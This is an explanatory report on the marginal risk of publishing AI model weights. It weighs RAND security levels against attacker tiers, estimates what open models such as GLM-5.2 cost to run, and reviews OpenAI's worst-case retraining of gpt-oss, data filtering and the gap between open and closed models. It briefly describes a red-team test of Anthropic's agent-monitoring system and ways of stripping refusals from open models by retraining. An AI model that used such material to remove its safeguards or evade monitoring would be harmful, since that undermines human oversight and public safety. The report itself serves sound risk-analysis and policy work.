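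According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a large security effort in April because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the targets required for returning to their earlier work.

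Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, that it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot assure any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a long list of further security improvements by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks, which RAND recommends for SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future, though it had done less on the matching physical security.

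Anthropic also recommends stronger security for the industry than it has promised to adopt on its own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that the recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The case for expensive security at any one company is also weaker if thieves could steal a similar model from a poorly protected competitor.

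Outside assessments are more limited. Nevo shares Anthropic's doubts about withstanding an attack by a top state. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. However, this test was of a related system and doesn't provide a figure for p.

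Any such figure would soon go out of date. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that separated state-sponsored hacking from the work of individuals. Better tools for lone attackers raise p at the bottom of the table unless developers improve their defences just as fast. If an amateur's chance of stealing a model rose from 1 percent to 20 percent, publication would add 80 percentage points instead of 99, but only because the closed model had become easier to steal.

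## Are the weakest thieves also the least dangerous users?

The calculation so far treats all attackers as equally dangerous once they have the model. RAND's tiers can't correct this, because they rank operations by the resources available for a theft. A trained microbiologist who has never broken into a computer may fall below OC1 as a thief, but with a model that helps produce a dangerous virus, that person could do far more harm than a gang of skilled hackers who want credit card numbers.

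Let p be the chance that an attacker would get the weights even if they weren't published, and let H be the extra harm expected from that attacker if it has them. Publication then adds (1 − p) × H in expected harm. An attacker's tier gives a rough idea of p but hardly any idea of H.

If H rose steeply enough from tier to tier, the weakest attackers would still hardly matter. In the earlier illustrative figures, publication by a developer at SL2 adds 99 percentage points to an OC1 attacker's chance of having the model and 1 point to an OC5 attacker's. The OC5 attacker would therefore have to do 99 times as much extra harm as the OC1 attacker for publication to matter equally in both cases. For OC4 the factor is about 20. For a developer at SL4, the factors are 5 for OC5 and 1.25 for OC4. These comparisons are between single attackers, so they leave out the much larger number of people at the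 bottom of the scale.

H includes only the damage that the model adds. States can do more damage than amateurs, perhaps even 99 times more, but a state that already runs a bioweapons programme employs experts, who may learn little from the model.

### Scientific skill and hacking skill

Developers that worry about biological weapons tend to describe the people they fear by scientific background. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the company added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with "basic STEM backgrounds" develop such weapons. That concern does not depend on whether those people could also break into a server.

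Some evidence suggests that people with little training gain a lot from AI models. James Zhang reviews it in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. In a trial published in March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading AI models and let another use only internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions.

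Making a weapon is harder than answering questions, and scholars of past weapons programmes consider tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people mostly get by doing the work, one of the main obstacles. Models have made progress here too. When OpenAI tested its own and other models in August 2025, the best scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The user must still do the laboratory work, such as culturing a virus, so the people who gain most may be those with some laboratory training and a few gaps in their skills, rather than complete novices.

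Experts may gain as well. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. So we can't assume that H is zero for the upper tiers. But for biological weapons the tiers are a poor guide to H, which may even fall as the tier rises.

### The reasons behind Google's security levels

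Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines critical capability levels, each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Google recommends a security level for each one, based on RAND's, and gives its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises Google for giving reasons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
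|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe harm | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe harm | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | Has already made AI progress much faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
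| Automating AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Level 4 |

Google added level 2+ to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate well-funded hackers. Measures to stop an employee from acting alone to access the weights appear only at level 3.

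Google says that leaking a model that helps with chemical or biological weapons could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it also says that the people who would probably gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be as capable at theft as OC3 groups. Google evidently gives the second reason more weight, since it does not call for level 3 security.

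The reasoning for cyberattack is different. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it thinks the damage from a theft would be manageable because it expects defenders to respond with automated defences and society to adapt. It is therefore prepared to accept some risk of theft by a state, and concludes that higher security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. Zhang is less hopeful. An attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard all of them, and early polling suggests that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

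Google argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that social defences could work against it. Google calls its research in this area exploratory, so the recommendation may change.

The two thresholds for AI research concern what a thief could build next. A thief with a model that accelerates research could develop more powerful models sooner, and the effects might last a long time. Google recommends only level 3 for such a model because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working systems, which a thief who takes only the weights would lack. With a model that automates research, anyone with enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds, and there might be no effective defence. Google recommends level 4 for such a model, even if that substantially hinders innovation, provided the whole industry adopts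 it.

Google's reasoning about automated research refers to actors "with adequate computational resources" and doesn't mention states. In practice, those actors are states and the largest technology companies. Many of those companies would never steal a rival's model but would certainly download one, so their p is low because they are unwilling to steal, not because they lack skill.

### How well the biological reasoning holds up

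In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for all three kinds of misuse. Version 3.1, the newest version Google DeepMind lists, raised this to 2+ but kept the reasoning about biological misuse almost word for word. That reasoning supports the new recommendation less well, because if the users of most concern are bad at stealing weights, it isn't obvious why a developer should add protection against insiders and well-resourced groups.

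The best explanation is probably that an employee or a crime syndicate with no interest in biology could still share the weights with people who want a weapon. The terrorist organisations in OC3 might want both the weights and the weapon themselves. Google doesn't state either possibility explicitly, though it mentions leaks as well as theft.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the change because insiders are increasingly recognised as a serious risk. It also points out that Google now tracks models below the biological threshold that could help people cause "significant" but not "severe" harm with biological weapons, but doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. This matters for weight security because Google recommends a RAND-based security level only for models that cross the higher threshold.

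AI tools that make lone attackers better at hacking could also undermine the reasoning, because the people who gain most from the model might no longer be bad at stealing it. Level 2+ would then protect much less than Google assumes.

### Why a modest security level can make publication a large change

For biological weapons, a model that needs only level 2+ in Google's table is not necessarily safer to publish than one that needs level 4. Google accepts 2+ because it expects that level to stop most of the people who would gain the most from the model. Publication gives the model to those same people, so it makes more difference the stronger Google's argument for modest security is.

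Suppose, for example, that the five attacker tiers would together do 100 units of extra harm if they all had the weights. For a model that helps make biological weapons, assume that 40 units come from OC1, 40 from OC2, 15 from OC3, 4 from OC4 and 1 from OC5. For a model that automates AI research, assume the reverse, with 1 unit from OC1, 4 from OC2, 15 from OC3, 40 from OC4 and 40 from OC5. The chances of theft are those used earlier for developers at SL2 and SL4.

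| Kind of model | Harm that publication adds at SL2 | Harm that publication adds at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82 units | 97 units |
| Automated AI research | 13 units | 59 units |

Publishing the biological model removes a great deal of protection at either security level. Publishing the research model removes little at SL2, because the attackers who matter would probably have stolen the weights anyway, but it removes much more if the developer has followed Google's advice and reached SL4. At the levels Google recommends, publication is therefore a large change for both models.

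The result depends on these shares, which are invented. If most of the biological harm came from state programmes, the first row would look more like the second. The example also ignores that people could use the developer's own service instead of the weights, though this probably matters less for biology than for most subjects, because developers try especially hard to block dangerous biology requests.

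The arguments about cyberattack and manipulation carry over to publication better than the biological argument does. Both rest on what defenders can do after a theft, and defenders can do at least as much after a release, because they know it has happened. But publication gives the model to many more attackers at once, whereas Google was reasoning about theft.

### Describing attackers by six attributes

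If one ranking can't describe both a thief and a user, an alternative is to describe people in more detail. Zhang proposes six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI models, from typing prompts into an existing service to altering weights and inventing new methods.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the person already knows about the relevant field, such as biology or hacking.
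- **Organisational capacity** runs from one person or a small cluster to an institution with 100 or more members.
- **Operational infrastructure** covers equipment and facilities, from a home computer to large laboratories or computing centres.
- **Financial capacity** runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from less than a day to more than six months.

Zhang drew partly on RAND's definitions for organisation, money and time, and on research into biological and other weapons of mass destruction for prior domain knowledge. RAND's tiers have no equivalent of prior domain knowledge, because they count only expertise that helps with theft.

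The financial tiers show how easily a group's ability to do harm can differ from its ability to steal weights. Zhang based them on the costs of real attacks, adjusted to 2026 prices. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, spent roughly $69 million on its sarin programme. That budget is well above the ceiling for OC4, but spending on chemists and a chemical plant doesn't make a group good at breaking into data centres.

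Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has been planning for months. The other is a group of five criminals who have hacking tools and rented infrastructure and want to make money quickly.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
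| Prior domain knowledge | 3 of 5, in biology | 2 of 5, in hacking |
| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5, under $1,000 | 3 of 5, $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5, one to six months | 2 of 5, one to seven days |

Zhang considers the researcher and the criminals broadly similar in overall capability, but they would bring very different resources to a theft. The researcher has an OC1 budget, no team and presumably no hacking skill, and being willing to spend months on it wouldn't make up for that. The criminals have money on the scale of OC3, but less time than even an OC2 operation and limited knowledge of their targets. They might count as OC2, though this isn't clear from RAND's table.

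They would also want different things from a model. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model is a useful collaborator for planning and solving practical problems. The criminals need it to fill gaps, for example by researching a target or explaining a software flaw. If a developer at SL2 published the weights, the researcher's chance of having them would rise by about 99 percentage points and the criminals' by about 90. These increases are similar, so nearly all of the difference between the two cases comes from H. A successful biological attack could kill many people, while the criminals' attacks would probably be more frequent and much less deadly.

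The attributes can also be hard to rate consistently. Zhang rates the researcher's technical sophistication at 2, which means being able to set up and run a model without help, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. That description fits tier 1, and a person at tier 1 might not be able to run downloaded weights. If the person who wrote a profile can misrate it by a tier, two companies filling in the same form could easily disagree.

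Domain knowledge also has to be rated separately for each field. The radicalised researcher scores 3 in biology but might score 1 in hacking, so comparing theft with use requires two profiles of the same person. None of the attributes covers motive, so a graduate researcher who would never hurt anyone gets almost the same profile as the radicalised one, and there are far more harmless researchers than radicalised ones.

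### What developers' policies reveal about attackers

Zhang also surveyed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 21, 2026, and collected every description of the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The descriptions have little in common. Amazon refers to someone who isn't an expert in the subject, G42 to someone with introductory biology experience, and Meta to small cells with low or moderate skill. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers in either area, and Anthropic describes none for cyberattacks.

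The company Magic gives the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to break critical infrastructure. Even this undergraduate is hard to place on RAND's scale, because the headcount matches OC1 but the time and budget match OC3.

Google DeepMind's description is the only one in the survey that compares the people who would gain from a model with one of RAND's attacker tiers. (Zhang used version 3.0, but the comparison is the same in 3.1.) The other policies may well have sound reasons for their security levels, but these descriptions don't show whether a developer's security keeps out the people the developer fears most. That is the main information a reader would need to estimate what publication would change.

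Vague descriptions also make safety tests harder to compare. Two companies can both report that a model gives attackers little help, even if one had novices in mind and the other had experts. Zhang wants developers to specify all six attributes in their policies and to explain, when they release a model, how their tests matched those profiles. An outside body would check this and keep a public register. The proposal would be most useful for open-weight releases, which can't be corrected later, but major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind.

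### The case for keeping one scale

RAND's scale is still worth keeping despite the mismatch. A developer has one set of defences around its weights, which has to work against everyone who tries to steal them. Its security team needs to know how strong an attacker it must stop, and the scale expresses that as a number from 1 to 5. Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, and nobody could build or audit a data centre against each of them.

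A shared scale also makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies' commitments to securing weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements that twelve developers' policies share. Google applies RAND's levels even to AI research, though it admits they weren't specifically designed for that, because it knows of no more useful reference.

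Sharing the scale works only if companies mean the same thing by it. Google adopts the goals behind RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures, and describes its own levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls that wording vague. Google's level 2+ is even harder to compare, because RAND has no such level and Google lists only measures that the level "may include". A competitor that claimed to be at 2+ might have taken quite different measures from Google's.

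It therefore seems better to keep the scale for theft and describe separately who would gain from the model. Google already does some of this by putting its reasons beside each level, and adding a short profile of the likely users would take little work. Even a single security level can need this kind of explanation. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft rules for SL5 buildings on US government standards for rooms that hold classified information. The standards that apply depend on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and AI systems acting on their own.

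## Can every attacker use the weights it downloads?

The calculations so far count everyone who has the weights as able to use them. This is nearly true of a small model that runs on a laptop. But the strongest open models of 2026 are far too large for an ordinary computer, so someone who downloads one also needs hardware, software and some skill to run it.

For example, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At full precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model takes up 1,488 gigabytes (GB), according to Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*. Z.ai also publishes a version with one byte per parameter, which takes up 744 GB. All the weights should be in fast memory while the model runs, even though it uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token.

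### Renting a server

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB per chip), which is enough for the one-byte version of the model but not the full-precision one. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to running the model with the free vLLM software, treats such a server as the standard setup and gives ready-made commands for starting the model. The user needs to be comfortable with a command line but doesn't need to know how to train a model.

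The rental company Jarvislabs charges $4.59 per H200 per hour (*NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)*, 2026). Eight of them cost $36.72 an hour, or about $880 a day. Chips that the company can take back at short notice cost half as much, while large cloud providers such as AWS charge more than double the standard price. Buying an eight-chip server costs roughly $350,000 to $420,000, over a third of the budget of an OC3 operation.

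### Compressed copies and other people's servers

Storing each parameter less precisely makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Nvidia's four-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up about 465 GB. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, describes its four-bit version as generally lossless on its download page, *GLM-5.2-GGUF*. Its two-bit version takes up roughly 240 GB, 84 percent less than the original, and picks the same next token as the original about 82 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the one-bit version. A different token isn't always a worse one, but small errors can add up over a long task.

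GLM-5.2 runs on consumer hardware only in compressed versions, and only on hardware at the expensive end, although Sivesind (2026) writes in *Alert* that anyone can run it on "consumer-grade hardware". Unsloth ran the one-bit version on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory at about 21.6 tokens a second. One user ran the four-bit version on a workstation with two professional graphics cards and 512 GB of ordinary memory and got about 3 tokens a second. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer takes nearly an hour, compared with about eight minutes on the Mac and two minutes from a typical hosting company.

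A user who goes through a host needs no special hardware. OpenRouter passes requests on to hosts, and its page *Z.ai* lists 24 providers of GLM-5.2. Many of them charge $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, and one charges less than a seventh of those prices. Z.ai itself sells subscriptions from $12.60 a month, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

A host can see every request, so it can filter requests and ban users much as the developer of a closed model can. It also presumably runs the version that Z.ai released, with the refusals intact. But a user banned by one host can try 23 others, so the screening is only as effective as that of the least strict host.

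Hosting also widens the gap between publication and theft. No reputable company would openly host a stolen model, so a thief has to find the hardware and get the model running without that help. A published model soon has legal hosts, setup guides and compressed versions. Unsloth even thanks Z.ai for "day zero access" to GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. An amateur who managed to steal a model of this size might barely be able to use it, but could use it for a few dollars if the developer had published it.

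### What the RAND budgets would buy

RAND's budgets are for attempting a theft. They are also a convenient measure of what each tier of attacker might spend on running a model, especially since an attacker who can download the weights doesn't have to pay to steal them.

The table gives the cost of three ways to use GLM-5.2. The cost of using a host is based on the common prices and ten tokens read for every token written. The cost of a private server is based on Jarvislabs' normal price. The last row is for retraining all the weights, which needs about four times as much memory as running the model, according to *GLM 5.2*, a page from Spheron, another hardware rental company. At full precision, retraining needs 47 H200s, or six servers.

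| Use of GLM-5.2 | Cost | OC1 ($1,000) | OC2 ($10,000) | OC3 ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a host | $18.40 per million tokens written | 54 million tokens | 540 million tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| One private server | $881 a day | 27 hours | 11 days | 3 years |
| Retraining on six servers | $5,288 a day | 4.5 hours | 2 days | 6 months |

An OC1 attacker can use a host's copy to write the equivalent of 40 million words, but can run a private copy for only about a day. An OC2 attacker can run one for a week or two. A lighter kind of retraining adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. It needs only about 50 percent more memory than running the model, so an OC2 attacker could afford several days of it.

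A crime syndicate in OC3 can afford everything in the table. RAND puts insiders in the same tier, but they have far less money, so their ability to use a published model may be closer to that of OC1 or OC2. The cost is trivial for OC4 and OC5.

Even attackers with enough money may not be able to get the larger setups. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster of chips to trying to buy drugs. Jarvislabs advertises more than 1,000 chips without a waiting list, but describes the 2026 supply of H200s as volatile. The shortage is likely to affect retraining a model more than running it, because a single server is easier to find than six that work together.

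### Do weights reproduce a closed system?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, some people feared that an open model with the same hacking ability would soon follow. In response, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that weights are only one part of such a system. An attacker would also need a harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and enough computing power to run it all.

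Lambert guesses that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, over ten times as many as GLM-5.2, and that running it would take about 100 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at around $10,000 a day. These figures are consistent, since 100 H100s have 8,000 GB of memory, or one byte per parameter. An OC1 budget would last less than two and a half hours, an OC2 budget one day and an OC3 budget 100 days. Lambert accepts that many people could still afford this, but far fewer than could download the file. Lambert therefore argues that an open Mythos "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", though it would give the best attackers better tools.

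Companies that host GLM-5.2 buy the hardware and divide the cost among their customers, so a teenager can pay for tokens instead of spending $10,000 on hardware. A host would charge more for a model ten times the size, but an amateur could probably still afford to try it. Some of the tools are available too. Unsloth gives setup instructions for two ready-made agent programs, Pi and Hermes Agent, which let a model carry out long tasks on a computer. These may not work as well as a harness that a developer builds for its own model, and Lambert thinks Mythos very likely has innovations in its harness.

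The reply works for people who are content to use a host. Someone who needs secrecy, or an altered model that hosts won't run, has to pay for private hardware, and Lambert's argument is strong in that case. That cost would keep OC1 and most OC2 attackers from doing much with a private copy of an 8-trillion-parameter model. The argument is much weaker for a model of GLM-5.2's size, since an OC2 attacker can run one for days and anyone with a good enough Mac can run a compressed version indefinitely.

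### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The cost of running a model doesn't indicate how much more dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI tried to measure that added danger before it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused unsafe requests, which gives little idea of what someone could do by changing the weights.

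Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could improve gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. They covered biology and hacking, but left out AI self-improvement because they considered gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level.

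For biology, OpenAI researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it on specialist questions and improved its use of a web browser. They compared the retrained model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse requests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the rest. It did better than human experts on written questions about making biological threats, but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

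The training did less for hacking. Wallace and colleagues used 264 practice exercises in which the model had to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error, and gpt-oss still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

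An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75 percent of them. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert the defenders, but an attacker could search a copy of open-source software for flaws unnoticed. A private copy of the weights is useful for this work because no developer or host sees the attempts.

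### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before release, the company tested whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, its threshold for stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most of its tests, another open model already scored about as well.

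Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish, so they weren't the only consideration. The margin in biology may also have been thin, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product than o3, as High in biology.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. That probably made gpt-oss look worse, which strengthens the case that it added little. The absolute results are less reassuring because the training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and none of the exercises used real, previously unknown software flaws. An attacker could also put back some of the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out.

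The imagined attacker doesn't match any single RAND tier. Its seven-figure computing budget is above the OC3 limit of $1 million and within the OC4 limit of $10 million, but its skill is in training models rather than breaking into companies. Few criminal groups are likely to have a training system as good as OpenAI's, so the study is a fairly demanding test of what attackers up to OC3 could do. It is weaker evidence about OC4, and it doesn't establish what an OC5 operation with up to $1 billion could do, though a state with that much money might train its own model instead.

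The results also don't apply to later models. GLM-5.2 is about six times the size of gpt-oss, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, considers worst-case testing with harmful retraining necessary before an open release. The hacking results have gone out of date fastest. Sivesind reports that by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Code in a test of finding one kind of software flaw.

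### Defences that stay in the weights

Users can train refusals out of open weights, so filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data is a more lasting defence.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested whether filtering training data makes a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that filtering can be more than ten times as effective at resisting such retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance. This is a big improvement, but over very weak defences, which the institute notes a few dozen training examples can undo in minutes. Anthropic's researchers also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

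OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well in biology. A model can learn a lot from the half that remains, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is weak evidence that the filtering worked unless the model has been tested.

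The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that even after thorough filtering of its training data, a model can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if the user or a search tool supplies it. This matters because Wallace and colleagues attribute much of their model's improvement in biology to browsing. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

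Filtering training data is probably less useful against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can leave out specialist virology and still have a good general model. But hacking depends heavily on programming, and Lambert guesses that a model can learn most of Mythos's hacking ability by becoming extremely good at code. A developer that filtered out enough code to prevent that would ruin the model for programming, its main commercial use.

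An attacker with the right data can also teach a filtered model what was filtered out. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice probably has. Filtering should therefore hinder novices far more than a state laboratory, which could supply the missing data itself.

Other built-in defences are less developed. "Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge after training, but attackers have broken leading ones by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Some researchers train models so that dangerous abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can withhold when it publishes the rest, but so far they have demonstrated this only at small scale. Encrypting the parameters so that a model runs only with permission is at an even earlier stage, and nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model.

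### Which tiers get full use?

The answer depends on both the attacker and the size of the model. The table compares GLM-5.2 with an open model of the size Lambert imagined for Mythos. It assumes RAND's budgets and no effective filtering.

| Attacker | GLM-5.2 | Model with 8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Partial: hosted use, and a slow or short-lived private copy | Little beyond what hosts allow |
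| OC2 | Partial: a private copy for days, with light retraining | Partial: hosted use, and a private copy for about a day |
| OC3, crime syndicate | Full, if it has people who can train models | Partial: a private copy for months, with limited retraining |
| OC3, insider | Partial: similar to OC1 or OC2 | Little to partial, depending on money |
| OC4 and OC5 | Full | Full |

"Partial" use is enough for many purposes. A criminal who wants help writing convincing scam messages doesn't need to retrain the model, and an OC1 budget pays for hundreds of thousands of messages. The limits matter more for long tasks that hosts would block, such as attacking a company's network for weeks.

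The lower tiers may also gain more over time, because attackers can share their work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that professional teams and well-resourced groups can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An OC1 attacker can then get a retrained model without paying for the retraining. For a model of GLM-5.2's size, that attacker still has to pay for a server, accept a slower compressed copy, or find a host willing to run the altered version.

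## Does publication matter if a similar model is already public?

The calculations so far assume that an attacker has to steal the model, copy it or get round the developer's safeguards, none of which is necessary if a similar model is already free to download. If the public model is equally good, r (the chance of getting a substitute) and f (its relative value) are both 1 in the earlier formula, (1 − p)(1 − rf), so a second release adds nothing for any tier. If the public model is 90 percent as useful, the second release adds at most 10 percentage points.

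### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues put this comparison at the centre of the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models, with older technology such as web search, or with some other reference point. They propose estimating it in six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
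2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and considered only one complete. They also worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and many such models run on a phone. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and, as of February 2024, there was no known case of criminals using open models for it successfully.

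The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers do. That advantage depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Measurements of the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

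The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. The easiest suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

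In the second test, models had to attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

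Together, the tests put the best open model four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap across many subjects by combining the results of different tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three months. By these estimates, the general gap grew slightly while the hacking gap shrank.

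Epoch AI's four-month estimate matches AISI's result on narrow tasks, so the disagreement comes from the simulated networks. Long attacks require a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, and open models may be further behind at this than at answering questions or solving short problems. Epoch AI also averaged over several months and finished before GLM-5.2 came out, while AISI matched individual models.

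But open models don't always lag most in hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking.

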